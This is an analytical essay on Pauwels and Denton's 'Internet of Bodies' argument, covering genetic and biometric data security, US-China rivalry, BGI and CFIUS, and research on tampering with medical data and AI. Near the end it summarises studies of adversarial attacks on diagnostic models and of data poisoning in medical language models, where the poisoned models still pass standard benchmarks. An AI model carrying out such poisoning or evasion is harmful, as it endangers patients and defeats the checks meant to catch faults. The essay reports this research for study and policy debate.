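# Eleonore Pauwels on the "Internet of Bodies" and the security of genetic and biometric data

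## What Pauwels and Denton mean by the Internet of Bodies

The Internet of Bodies is the network of devices on or inside people's bodies that send data about those bodies to other computers. Examples include fitness trackers and pacemakers that send data to a cardiologist. In 2018 Eleonore Pauwels and Sarah W. Denton, two technology policy researchers, used the term in an argument about privacy and security. They argued that once artificial intelligence (AI) analyses the data, whoever has it gains a new kind of power over people, and that neither governments nor technology companies were ready to guard it.

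At the time, Pauwels directed the AI Lab at the Wilson Center, a policy research institute in Washington. Denton was a research assistant there and a research fellow at George Mason University's Institute for Philosophy and Public Policy. According to Global Center's *Eleonore Pauwels*, a later biography, Pauwels had earlier been a European Commission official, and she was a research fellow at the United Nations University in 2018 and 2019.

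Pauwels and Denton wrote three texts together in 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Denton, Pauwels, et al., 2018), published in March with Yujia He and Walter G. Johnson as supporting authors, made the case to policymakers. *Searching for Privacy in the Internet of Bodies*, published that spring in the Wilson Quarterly, the centre's magazine, made it to general readers and explained the idea to newcomers. Their law review article, *The Internet of Bodies: Life and Death in the Age of AI* (2018), is in the California Western Law Review 55(1), an issue mostly about AI, ethics and law.

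### Genomic and biometric data

Genomic data records all or large parts of a person's DNA sequence. Biometric data is measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify someone, such as their face, fingerprints, iris or voice. Connected devices also collect a lot of data that is ordinarily neither, such as step counts and blood pressure, but Pauwels and Denton worry most about genomic and biometric data.

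A person can change a stolen password but not a stolen genome. A sequence stolen from someone at 20 will still describe them at 70, and it will probably reveal more by then, because geneticists keep learning what particular variants do. It also partly describes relatives who never gave a sample, since a child gets half of its DNA from each parent and full siblings share about half on average. In *Cybersecurity of Genomic Data* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attributes the special status of genomic data to a combination of properties that other kinds of data have only in part, and says that existing policies and technical controls do not adequately address the risks.

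The comparison with passwords has limits, though. A thief can use a stolen password immediately, but to profit from a stolen genome, someone has to interpret it, connect it to a name and find a use for it. Most of what a doctor can learn from it about common diseases is only a probability. Biometrics such as faces are nearly as hard to replace as genomes, but people show their faces to strangers all day, so secrecy never protected them. A database adds the link from a face to a name and a file.

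### The argument of the essay

Pauwels and Denton open with a story set in 2075. A "World Technology Service", founded in 2030, runs a platform called the Cloudmind, which holds everyone's biometrics and uses them to tailor services from health care to crime prevention. Small drones known as guardians follow each person and send the platform data on their face, voice, location, emotions and even thoughts. The state made guardians compulsory in 2040, supposedly to fight human trafficking, banking fraud and identity theft. The youngest generation no longer knows what personal privacy meant to its grandparents.

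"Cloudmind" has an older, more benign meaning: several minds, human or machine, that merge to solve problems or create things together. Denton and colleagues quoted this definition in their March report, then asked what would happen if a state made such merging mandatory in the name of national security. The 2075 story reads like an answer to that question, except that the minds no longer collaborate and the drones only report on them.

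Pauwels and Denton say that the vision "may or may not come to fruition", and later that the world is not entering an Orwellian state just yet. A writer for CPO Magazine, a trade publication on privacy, nonetheless described the story as a warning of such a state by 2075. The story is better treated as an illustration. It can't be tested as a forecast because Pauwels and Denton don't describe the events that would lead from a wristband someone chose to buy to a drone that nobody may refuse.

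After discussing 2075, Pauwels and Denton return to the Internet of Things, the billions of household and industrial objects with a network connection. Coffee makers and jet engines already transmit data about themselves. They argue that the same sort of network is now starting to collect sensor data about people. Their list of devices includes wearables such as Fitbits, "intelligent implants", brain-computer interfaces, which pick up signals from the brain, and portable DNA sequencers. They propose two names for the whole set, the "Internet of Living Things" and the "Internet of Bodies", and treat them as interchangeable.

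This is a loose category. It includes portable sequencers, which analyze a drop of blood or saliva and are not attached to anyone. Pauwels and Denton also count facial recognition and national identity databases as cases of governments "tapping into" the Internet of Bodies, although a street camera has no contact with the body and the data in an identity register may come from a single visit to an office. All their examples involve data about the body that ends up in databases someone can link to each other.

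Linked databases also lead Pauwels and Denton to Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who wrote in the 1970s about "biopower", the ways in which modern states govern by managing life itself, through such things as public health, birth rates and the training of bodies. They quote his phrase about "the subjugation of bodies and the control of populations" and argue that AI magnifies his concern. The idea fits a database of genomes in one respect, because biopower works on individuals and whole populations at once, and an analyst can look up one person in the database or search for patterns across millions. But Pauwels and Denton stretch the idea to companies with little comment, although a company that wants to sell something has different aims from a state that wants obedience. They also stretch it to the dead, with the example of Luka, a start-up whose chatbot let people converse with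 an imitation of a co-founder's dead friend.

The essay's most practical claim is that the large platforms guarding people's data have a potential conflict of interest. They profit when data is shared and put to new uses, but they are also, in Pauwels and Denton's words, "often our last line of defense" against theft. Pauwels and Denton cite the exposure of about 87 million Facebook users' data to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. This case fits their point better than a hack would have, because a company with excellent defences against theft can still be careless about whom it gives access to. An outside developer gathered the data through access that Facebook gave to apps, and passed it to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

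An obvious reply is that a platform that leaks data loses customers, and that Google can afford better security than a hospital can. Pauwels had made a similar point in *The Internet of Living Things*, which she wrote alone for Scientific American in July 2017. There she credited Google and Amazon with offering "the most sophisticated cybersecurity strategies" to biomedical projects. The two positions are compatible, because a company has good commercial reason to keep outsiders away from its data but much weaker reason to limit what it and its partners do with that data.

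### What the authors report and what they ask

The essay mixes reported facts with questions about what could happen, and much of its force comes from the questions. Pauwels and Denton describe an Apple study that uses watch data to find irregular heart rhythms and Project Baseline, a Google-backed effort to "map human health". They also report that someone collected photographs and saliva from students on a Chinese campus for a database of faces and genomes, that Chinese police wear glasses that identify people in real time, and that India has made enrolment in a biometric database compulsory. They ask whether governments might one day require genetic testing, what will happen when AI is combined with genome editing, and what skilled hackers could do inside a DNA or brain-imaging database.

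Pauwels and Denton also make unqualified predictions, for instance that others will increasingly use people's personal information without their direct knowledge or consent. The essay reports facts that show large-scale data collection, but it mostly raises the harms as questions. It contains no case in which a state or a criminal took genomic data from a connected device and used it against the person it came from.

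Some details also changed between the March report and the essay. Denton and colleagues described brain implants that monitor thoughts and memories as a future technology, whereas the essay describes brain-computer interfaces as already sending information to the cloud. In 2018 that was true of headbands that measure brain waves for meditation or games, but they were far from able to stream thoughts. The March report also mentions a country-wide DNA database within Aadhaar, India's identity scheme. Aadhaar holds fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and the essay correctly calls it a biometrics database. The March report's error shows how easily this literature can confuse genetic and biometric data, even though a fingerprint, unlike DNA, cannot reveal a relative's risk of cancer.

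### One reading, from sensor to prediction

The essay describes the flow of data in pieces. The March report describes it more fully, again through fiction, in a story about an arm implant called Aegis and an AI assistant called Niko. Readers can follow a single measurement through the story and ask at each point who can see it.

The implant measures the wearer's blood pressure, which is 139/99 that morning. At first, only the wearer and anyone who can get into the implant have the reading. The implant then streams it to the cloud, on computers that a company owns. The company and any contractor that stores its data now have copies, which a court could demand or a thief could steal. The implant also updates the wearer's location every five minutes, so the company knows where each reading came from.

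In the cloud, the reading is combined with the wearer's genetic variants, saliva analysis and face images, along with other people's records. The pooled records train a machine-learning model, an AI program that finds patterns in many past cases and applies them to a new one. Researchers who build "precision medicine" (treatment fitted to a patient's own biology) and the model's developers can access the data. The model might predict that the wearer has a high risk of a stroke, and in the story, physicians receive the results. Elsewhere in the report, Denton and colleagues suggest that such data could also be used to set insurance premiums or estimate who will commit a crime.

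That last step matters most for their argument because the prediction is new information, which the wearer never disclosed and may not know exists. A person can consent to a blood pressure reading without knowing what a model will predict from the reading and their genome together.

Later in the story, a court summons the wearer for attending an illegal meeting of amateur biologists. He suspects the cameras in the streetlights, but the implant in his arm often reports his location and could also have given him away. Pauwels and Denton don't say which system did.

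Parts of the chain existed by 2018. Denton and colleagues cite the Royal Free, a London hospital trust that shared the records of about 1.6 million patients with Google's DeepMind, without the patients' agreement, for an app that warns of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had failed to comply with the law.

The chain is not inevitable, however, because engineers can do some of the analysis in the device itself, so that less raw data has to leave it. Chatterjee, Mohseni and Sen (2022), in *Bioelectronic Sensor Nodes for Internet of Bodies*, include such "in-sensor analytics" among the topics of their field. This would weaken the cloud company's position considerably, but it would do less to protect the prediction, which can be sent elsewhere even if the reading stays on the device.

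### Other meanings of the term

Pauwels and Denton did not invent the name "Internet of Bodies", which technology journalists were using by 2014. The legal scholar Andrea Matwyshyn defined it for law and policy at a conference in June 2016 and published her fullest account, *The Internet of Bodies*, in 2019. She defines it as a network of bodies that depend to some degree on the internet, AI and similar technologies to stay intact and to work. She distinguishes three generations of devices: those outside the body, those inside it, and those that meld with it.

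Matwyshyn is concerned above all with code that injures people. In one of her examples, a computer that surgeons were relying on during a heart procedure froze when it began a routine malware scan, and they couldn't use it for about five minutes, though no one had stolen any data. An insulin pump with faulty software is a central case for her because it can kill its user, whereas for Pauwels and Denton a pump matters chiefly as another source of data. A mail-in DNA test has no code that could hurt anyone's body, so it falls outside her definition, but it is close to the center of theirs.

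Pauwels and Denton differ from Matwyshyn more in emphasis than in doctrine. In *The 'Internet of Bodies' Is Here. Are Courts and Regulators Ready?*, Matwyshyn (2018) also asks who may use data from the body. She imagines the maker of a brain prosthesis going bankrupt and an insurer buying the right to monitor the device's readings, a scenario that would also fit Pauwels and Denton's account.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, address both concerns. In RAND's *The Internet of Bodies* (2020), the mathematician Mary Lee describes an "ecosystem" made up of personal health data and the connected devices that either collect it or can alter how the body works. A device needs to meet only one of these conditions, so the definition covers both fitness trackers and pacemakers. Some devices would meet both, like the artificial lens in RAND's *The Perils of Connecting Our Bodies to the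 Internet* (2018), which corrects a patient's sight and might one day record everything the patient sees. The term was still in use in 2026, when *Idiobionics*, a paper on privacy in intelligent prostheses, cited both RAND and Matwyshyn.

Which meaning of the term one has in mind matters when judging remedies. A security update that keeps attackers out of a pacemaker does not limit how its manufacturer uses years of heart records, and a strict privacy law will not fix a pump that delivers the wrong dose.

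### From living things to bodies

The data-centred meaning goes back to Pauwels's earlier work. Her 2017 piece for Scientific American begins with an imaginary health worker in Recife, Brazil, who puts a pregnant woman's blood into a sequencer the size of a USB stick and finds a mutated Zika virus. The sequencer was a real device, the MinION, sold by the British company Oxford Nanopore. A team from Birmingham had taken the technology to Guinea in 2015 and sequenced 142 Ebola genomes, with results in under 24 hours. Users could send their sequences to the company's cloud laboratory, Metrichor, for storage and interpretation.

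In this version the living things include viruses, soil microbes and wild species as well as people, and the tone is hopeful. Pauwels imagines "bio-citizens", such as students who detect resistant bacteria, neighbours who search the local soil for microbes that can fight them, and patients who catch a cancer early from a blood test at home. Cheap sequencing would let people who aren't specialists use genomics. She presents this as a future the technology makes it possible to imagine, not as a prediction.

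Her doubts in 2017 were about money and ownership. A laboratory has to compare a new sequence with known ones to interpret it, and private companies such as 23andMe hold many of the useful known sequences and sell access to them. A few cloud providers own the storage and computing. The public might therefore supply the DNA and then pay to learn what it means. As a remedy, she proposed a "global data commons", a shared store that citizens and researchers could use to make their own discoveries.

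By the spring of 2018, Pauwels had mostly shifted her focus from microbes to the human body. The essay she wrote with Denton drops the bio-citizen, and in its opening story sensors follow the public instead of being held by it. Some of her earlier wording remains. In 2017 Pauwels wrote that open-source efforts would have to balance global conflicts over ownership. The essay repeats this point, but the conflicts are now over who "owns, steals, or benefits from genetic secrets".

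## The case that genetic and biometric data are a strategic asset

That phrase echoes the title of an earlier policy brief, which Pauwels wrote for the Wilson Center with Apratim Vidyarthi, an engineer by training. Pauwels and Vidyarthi (2017), in *Who Will Own The Secrets In Our Genes?*, warned that the United States could lose its lead in precision medicine to China, and that the loss would matter for national security as well as for business. Their argument comes down to four steps:

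1. AI makes large genomic datasets valuable. Scientists can read a genome but don't know what most of it does. Machine learning could help them find out, but it needs genomes, medical records and data on daily life from a great many people.
2. Whoever holds the most data will lead in medicine. The first company to learn which genetic markers reveal an early cancer can patent the test and keep the rest of what it knows as a trade secret.
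3. The same knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Research that leads to vaccines and antibiotics also matters for biodefence, and perhaps for enhancing soldiers.
4. Genomic data is therefore part of a nation's "security arsenal", and another country's access to it is a security matter.

Pauwels and Vidyarthi made this case with some doubt. They wrote of "pervasive uncertainty" about how well machine learning would work in biology, since a program might link a mutation to a disease without showing what the mutation does. They also wanted cooperation with China and warned against a technological Cold War.

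One of their comparisons exaggerates the gap between Chinese and American funding. They compare a $9 billion Chinese programme with an American one that began with $215 million, but the Chinese figure covers 15 years and the American figure is a single year's budget. China's average would be $600 million a year, still nearly three times as much.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that the knowledge is dual-use to the claim that the data are a national asset. Human biology is much the same everywhere, so a laboratory in Shenzhen can learn what most genes do from Chinese volunteers. It needs American data only if Americans differ in some useful way, or if the aim is to learn about particular Americans. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *China's Collection of Genomic and Other Healthcare Data from America* (2021) later gave both reasons, suggesting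 that the ethnic diversity of the US population makes its data especially valuable and that health records could help a foreign government blackmail individuals.

Pauwels went further in a solo interview with Mercy Kuo, *The Great US-China Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence Race*, for the magazine The Diplomat in August 2017. She said that access to American genomic data gives China "a knowledge advantage" in military biology research. As an example of such research, she cited a defensive American project, a $15 million effort to design probiotics that protect soldiers from stomach illnesses.

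In a December 2018 article for the United Nations' magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018), Pauwels predicted that powerful states and large technology companies might compete openly for people's data. She called one possible result "cyber-colonization", in which powerful states use AI and biotechnology to understand, and potentially control, the populations and ecosystems of other countries. The knowledge they would gain was what she called "bio-intelligence". An October version of the passage, in the World Economic Forum's *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, was more alarming. It described AI's influence over populations as "almost certain to be the theatre for future conflicts", a phrase that does not appear in the December article.

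"Cyber-colonization" is a hard claim to test because Pauwels doesn't say what control would look like. The closest thing to an example, from the COVID-19 pandemic, involved access to health data, which falls far short of control over a population. BGI, a genomics company based in Shenzhen, said in August 2020 that it had set up laboratories in 18 countries within six months. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US congressional commission concluded that such laboratories gave Chinese researchers access to foreign health data.

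### iCarbonX and PatientsLikeMe

The brief's main example was iCarbonX, another Shenzhen company, which Jun Wang founded in 2015. Wang hoped to sequence 100 million genomes, add other data about the same people, and train software to predict their health. In January 2017 iCarbonX bought a stake in PatientsLikeMe, a Massachusetts website where people with chronic illnesses compare symptoms and treatments. The site had more than 500,000 members and sold data about them to drug companies.

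PatientsLikeMe (2017) announced that it had raised more than $100 million from iCarbonX and an existing investor, Invus, but did not say how much each put in. People usually describe the deal as a $100 million investment by iCarbonX, which slightly oversimplifies it. iCarbonX took a minority stake and two of the five board seats. It became the majority owner later that year, according to MedCity News' *U.S. regulators forcing PatientsLikeMe's Chinese majority owner to sell its stake* (2019).

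Pauwels and Vidyarthi saw theft as the risk in the deal. They asked whether existing defences could protect so much health data from hackers and industrial spies, and pointed to Meum, the phone app in which iCarbonX's customers entered information about themselves. They did not suggest that the Chinese government might ask iCarbonX for the data. In the Diplomat interview, Pauwels said that iCarbonX was "getting a hold over" the patients' data, but the weak points she named were again the app and cloud storage.

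US reviewers seem to have worried more about the owner. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, raised its concerns with PatientsLikeMe in 2018. The companies had never notified it of the deal, and CFIUS can reopen a completed deal that it hasn't cleared. That August, as Orrick's *Grindr and PatientsLikeMe Outcomes Show Non-Cleared Transactions' Exposure to CFIUS Scrutiny* (2019) explains, Congress told CFIUS to look at whether an American company holds "sensitive personal data" about US citizens. In April 2019 the television network CNBC reported that CFIUS was making iCarbonX sell its stake. The health news site STAT confirmed this through someone who had seen the terms of sale, according to KFF Health News' *Alexa, Will You Transmit This Health Data, Please?*

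CFIUS gave no public explanation, so outsiders had to infer its reasons. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Prominent Divestiture Orders Demonstrate CFIUS's Focus on Access to Sensitive Personal Data* (2019), noted that PatientsLikeMe held names, dates of birth, genome analyses, test results and family histories. The firm thought CFIUS feared that a foreign power could use such information to watch, influence or blackmail people. CFIUS was also making a Chinese company sell Grindr, a gay dating app that recorded users' locations and HIV status.

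The forced sale supports the brief as a prediction about policy, since within about two years the US government was treating a website for patients as a security matter. The sale is much weaker evidence that the danger was real, because neither law firm describes iCarbonX misusing the data.

CFIUS's remedy was also narrow, because it dealt only with the owner's nationality. Lovett and Muoio reported in *UnitedHealth Group acquires PatientsLikeMe* that UnitedHealth Group bought the site in June 2019 and put it in its research arm. UnitedHealth also owns the largest health insurer in the United States, so a patient who feared that an insurer might one day learn too much had little reason to feel safer. PatientsLikeMe has since moved to a company called Fuze Health.

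### Economic advantage

Pauwels moves quickly between economic advantage, surveillance and weapons, sometimes within one answer. A bulletin from American counterintelligence officials, *Safeguarding Our Future* (2022), separates them more carefully, with different entries for privacy, intelligence, economic and military risks. The separation matters because the evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others.

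Edward You, then an FBI agent who worked on biological threats, made the economic claim most boldly in 2015 when he said, "Whoever has the largest and most diverse data set is going to win." China's government had long acted on a similar belief. In 1997, while American teams were searching for disease genes in China, the geneticist Jiazhen Tan wrote to President Jiang Zemin urging him to protect the country's genetic resources. Export controls followed in 1998. *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies*, a 2025 post by Yang, a student fellow at Stanford, recounts this history and adds that Chinese regulators later penalised BGI itself for sending genetic data abroad without permission.

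Yang argues that American worries about genomic data are also mainly economic. One complaint is that the exchange is unequal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Links in Healthcare* (2020) describes the Chinese government as seeking American health data while tightening the rules for foreign firms that want Chinese data.

UK Biobank and the China Kadoorie Biobank, which each follow about half a million people, offer a rough test of whether the country with the most data gains the most from it. In *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Yves Moreau (2026), a University of Leuven professor who studies the misuse of DNA data, found more than 16,000 scientific publications linked to UK Biobank and about 550 linked to Kadoorie. His search was crude, and publication counts don't measure drugs or patents, but a thirtyfold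 difference between projects of the same size is hard to dismiss. He thinks China's restrictions on sharing raw genetic data may be a key reason for the gap.

That result suggests that a country can lose a lot of research by tightly controlling its data as a national asset. But Chinese scientists are among the heaviest users of UK Biobank, so China benefits from other countries' openness while it restricts access to its own data. This imbalance worries American officials, although most of the access is lawful.

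The main objection to You's claim is that having data does not mean being able to use it. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2022), in *China's Biomedical Data Hacking Threat*, point out that laboratories record and label biological data differently. Someone with a stolen file may not know how its makers collected the samples, what they corrected or which entries are wrong, and cleaning it takes skilled people who understand the original experiment. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley conclude that the threat from acquisition alone is "very unclear", and they urge intelligence agencies to study what Chinese laboratories can do with data instead of only counting what they take.

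AI may have made some of that work easier since 2022, but the problem remains. In *AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure*, Holko, Wilbanks and Howell (March 2026) still list inconsistent labels and incompatible formats among the main obstacles. They share Pauwels's view, calling biological data "a strategic asset for national power" and comparing it to advanced computer chips. But they also say that large datasets don't automatically produce reliable models, and that China's rapid collection has strained its ability to manage the data.

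Moreau describes China as second only to the United States in biological and health research, though still behind in drugs and biotechnology. He attributes its rise in research mainly to funding. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that American data is helping to fuel China's medical industry, but it doesn't name a drug or test that came from that data. How much of China's progress depends on foreign genomes is still unknown, but the belief that data brings economic power shapes policy in both China and the United States.

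### Surveillance of a state's own population

There is much better evidence that states use DNA and biometrics to watch their own people. In the UN Chronicle article, Pauwels returns to the Chinese students from her essay with Denton and says that 5,000 of them gave photographs and saliva without informed consent. Her source was a December 2017 Wall Street Journal report on China's national DNA database.

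That database had about 100 million profiles in 2020, according to Moreau, who thinks it now has more than 150 million. The American equivalent has about 20 million. Chinese authorities are secretive even about the total, so outsiders can't easily find out what happened to one group of students' samples.

The collection went furthest in Xinjiang, the western region where many Uyghurs live. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, authorities there collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types under a programme covering all residents aged 12 to 65. They linked the results to identity numbers in a searchable database. The collection took place alongside mass detention and is the clearest case of the harm that Pauwels feared.

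China's police DNA system differs from the "faces and genomes" database that Pauwels described. Police DNA profiles usually cover only about 20 short stretches of DNA. They can identify a person or point to a relative but reveal little about health, which is why Moreau classes them as biometric data. To build the system, China needed police officers, sampling kits and sequencing equipment (some of it supplied by American companies) rather than AI breakthroughs or anyone else's genomes.

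Moreau has seen no substantial evidence that Chinese authorities collect foreigners' DNA profiles for policing or mass surveillance, but foreign data has contributed to surveillance less directly. In 2014 researchers at Duke University in North Carolina filmed people on campus to build a dataset for software that follows a person from one camera to the next. Duke withdrew the dataset in 2019 because the filming had breached its ethical approval. Moreau and his colleagues have collected more than 3,000 papers published after the withdrawal that mention the dataset. They estimate that about three quarters of them used it, and that over 80% involved researchers from China. The students at Duke were probably never the targets, but their images helped to develop technology for tracking other people.

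Pauwels and Denton wrote in 2018 that it was uncertain what India would do if it applied AI to Aadhaar, its biometric identity database. A few months later, India's Supreme Court upheld compulsory use of Aadhaar for welfare payments and income tax but stopped private companies from demanding it. The agency that runs the scheme has since used machine learning to detect fake fingerprints. This modest use protects cardholders as well as the state, but a database that can confirm the identity of more than a billion people would be a powerful tool for a government with worse intentions.

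### The case of BGI

The Chinese company BGI best fits Pauwels's fears because it handles foreign patients' DNA and has worked for the police in Xinjiang. In 2013 it bought Complete Genomics, a Californian maker of sequencing machines. Pauwels and Vidyarthi called the purchase "a sharp blow" in the competition between the United States and China. Illumina, the leading American manufacturer, had warned Washington about the purchase, but as a competitor it had its own reasons to object.

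Moreau confirmed that a BGI subsidiary did forensic DNA work in Xinjiang, but found that BGI was not among the main suppliers there and that the American companies Thermo Fisher and Promega seemed at least as important. Of 6,935 papers involving BGI, he found 25 written jointly with the Chinese military, most of them ordinary medical research. Only two worried him, both about how people adapt to high altitude, which matters to Chinese troops in Tibet.

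Moreau is far more critical of BGI's prenatal test, NIFTY, which checks a pregnant woman's blood for chromosomal disorders in the fetus. Photographs of a screen at China's national gene bank in Shenzhen, taken in May 2017, show 1.99 million samples in a "global" NIFTY database and 1.77 million in a Chinese one. He thinks this strongly suggests that researchers in China could see foreign customers' DNA data at the time. BGI's privacy policy allows it to keep "anonymized" data, and he doubts that its managers would fear a foreign court as much as the Chinese state. He therefore considers the privacy risk of using BGI's sequencing services unacceptable, even without proof of misuse.

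The US government has since taken a harder line. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred imports from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech unless importers can show that no forced labour was involved. The department also said that the companies help authorities in Xinjiang use genetic data to monitor ethnic minorities, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). BGI denied using forced labour, Tang reported for the Associated Press in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026). MGI said it would challenge the decision, according to Ma's *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The ban's legal basis is forced labour, so it doesn't settle what BGI does with foreign patients' data.

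### Weapons aimed at particular groups

The most frightening claim, that biomedical data could help someone develop biological weapons, has the least support. When Kuo asked about this in the Diplomat interview, Pauwels replied that "personalized bio-attacks are increasingly possible" and that malicious actors could aim pathogens at specific populations. She gave no example of anyone who had tried. The claim does not appear in her brief with Vidyarthi or in the UN Chronicle article.

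Others voiced related fears at the time. The Financial Times' *Biotechnology* (2017) reported on You's campaign to persuade Americans that genomic data could help create "fearsome bioweapons" as well as medicines. This worry is broader than the fear of weapons that target particular groups, because it includes weapons that harm people indiscriminately.

Yang disagrees with Pauwels about feasibility and writes that experts regard genetic weapons as "a distant prospect, at best". Yang adds that the United States has less to fear from them because its population is so mixed. The claim about feasibility rests on a 2023 Washington Post article. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the article can't settle what will be possible in another ten years. The claim about mixed populations is reasonable for a country as a whole but would not reassure a small minority within it.

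Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley give a more general reason for doubt. They write that since the 1980s, officials have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that advances in biology would soon create new threats, because the officials focused on materials and techniques and overlooked the skill and teamwork needed to use them. The next warning could still be right, but this record is a good reason to ask for evidence of an actual programme, which Pauwels did not offer.

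The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wrote its 2021 fact sheet to alarm Americans about China's interest in their DNA, yet the fact sheet did not mention such weapons. It warned about blackmail, surveillance and lost business.

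## What laboratory attacks and recorded breaches show

From 2019 on, Pauwels wrote more about the danger that someone might change people's data, not just copy it to blackmail or watch them. If someone alters a CT scan, a doctor might give a healthy patient chemotherapy or send a sick one home, whereas a patient whose scan is only copied loses some privacy but still gets the right treatment.

Pauwels made this argument alone in *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli*, a World Economic Forum article from May 2019. She used the term "data-poisoning" for any manipulation of data to deceive. (Machine-learning researchers usually use it only for corrupting the examples a model learns from.) She warned that it "may soon infect country-wide genomics databases". She also described "a likely scenario" in which hackers corrupt automated drug production, create and spread a drug-resistant bacterium,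 and then frighten the public with false stories about antibiotics. She gave no probability for it. Every step would have to succeed, so the whole scenario is less likely than any single step.

Two years after the warning, Pauwels (2021) wrote that attacks on medical and genetic data "have already resulted in the manipulation of sensitive information". Her paper, *Cyber-biosecurity*, was written for a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats. Her examples were cancer data in CT scans and the DNA sequences in people's genomes. She thought the worst damage would be to public trust in hospitals, laboratories and governments. Her evidence on medical and genomic data came from three pieces of research.

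### Three laboratory attacks

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues trained a program to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists each read 80 scans from a public collection without knowing that the program had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings (99%) where the program had added it, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings (90%) where the program had removed it. The 90% comes from the paper's table of individual patients; its headline figure for removals is 94%. The radiologists made only one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans.

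Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. Added tumours now fooled them 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 70% according to its results section. For removed tumours, the figures were 87% and 90% respectively. The warning helped a good deal with added tumours but very little with removed ones, probably because a doctor can re-examine a suspicious lump but not one that has been erased from the scan.

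The three radiologists in the study had two, five and seven years of experience, so the study doesn't support Pauwels's 2019 claim that the false images "deceived even the most skilled doctors". It also tested only one step of a diagnosis, and hospitals often follow a suspicious scan with another scan or a biopsy before they treat anyone. Mirsky and colleagues answer that the fear and the months of follow-up would be enough for some attackers, such as one who wants a politician to drop out of an election.

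One part of the study took place outside the laboratory. With a hospital's permission, the team intercepted and manipulated a scan of a medical dummy on the hospital's internal network, where scans travelled unencrypted.

For skin cancer, Pauwels cites Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in the journal Science. The underlying numbers come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained three AI models to diagnose diseases from images. They then changed the images by amounts too small for a person to see, and measured how often the models were still right:

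| Diagnosis | Unaltered images | Altered, with access to the model | Altered, without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease caused by diabetes | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Scores of 0% are worse than random guessing because the alterations push each answer towards the wrong diagnosis. For the last column, the researchers designed the alterations on a separate model of the same type, so a real attacker would need to know or guess the target model's type.

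The attack made tiny changes across a photograph of a mole, though Pauwels describes it as changing a few pixels in a biopsy picture. More importantly, these changes fool only the software, unlike those in the CT study. A dermatologist looking at the altered photograph would still see a harmless mole, so the danger is greatest where nobody checks the program's decision.

That affects who is likely to try it. Finlayson and colleagues were thinking mostly of insurance fraud, such as a doctor who alters a picture so that an insurer's software approves an unnecessary operation. The doctor already has the picture, so he or she doesn't need to hack anything.

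The evidence on genomes comes from *Personalized medicine software vulnerability uncovered by Sandia researchers*, a 2019 press release from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. To interpret a patient's DNA, software matches millions of short fragments to a standard human genome. Researchers at Sandia and the University of Illinois found a flaw in one widely used matching program that could let an attacker change the patient's data during this matching. A doctor might then prescribe a drug that is useless or toxic for that patient.

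The researchers showed this on a simulated network with simulated genetic data. They told the developers, who fixed the program. Sandia National Laboratories knew of no attack that had used the flaw and said it did not affect home DNA tests, which read DNA by a different method.

### From experiments to real tampering

None of this research records a criminal or a state altering a patient's scan or genome. Pauwels's phrase "have already resulted" is defensible only if it includes researchers who tampered with public scans, a dummy's scan and simulated DNA. Most readers would take it to mean that attackers had done this to real patients. The only hostile operation she describes in that passage is a 2020 phishing campaign that aimed to steal passwords from organisations that kept COVID-19 vaccines cold. She suggests that the attackers might have wanted to manipulate information about the vaccines,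 but she does not report that they did so.

She also wrote that such tampering is "extremely hard to detect", which would help to explain why nobody had reported a case, since a hospital can't report a false tumour that it never noticed. But there would also be no reports if nobody had ever tried. Some attackers would have to tell the hospital about the tampering, such as the blackmailer imagined by Mirsky and colleagues, who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced attacks of the kind they studied "have yet to be found" in health care.

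Some scholars of biological weapons object more broadly that warnings like these leave out how much practical skill biology takes. Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris argued this in 2014, and Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did later.

Pauwels offers a reply in her 2021 paper, although she doesn't name these critics. She writes that automated laboratories turn technical skill and "tacit knowledge" into software instructions, so their users need less of both. Her argument is stronger for tampering than for weapons, because ruining a diagnosis doesn't require getting any biology to work, as developing a drug or a pathogen does. The CT program automatically placed its tumours and blended them into the lung, without a radiologist's help.

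Finlayson and colleagues worried that rules written before anyone had seen a real attack might guard against the wrong one and slow down useful tools. They still favoured some modest precautions, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured.

Later experiments have shown the danger in newer systems too. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, another laboratory study, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used real patients' data to test language models on prevention, diagnosis and treatment. They did poison training data in the strict sense. The poisoned models scored about as well as before on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

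### Anthem, Quest and the pacemaker recall

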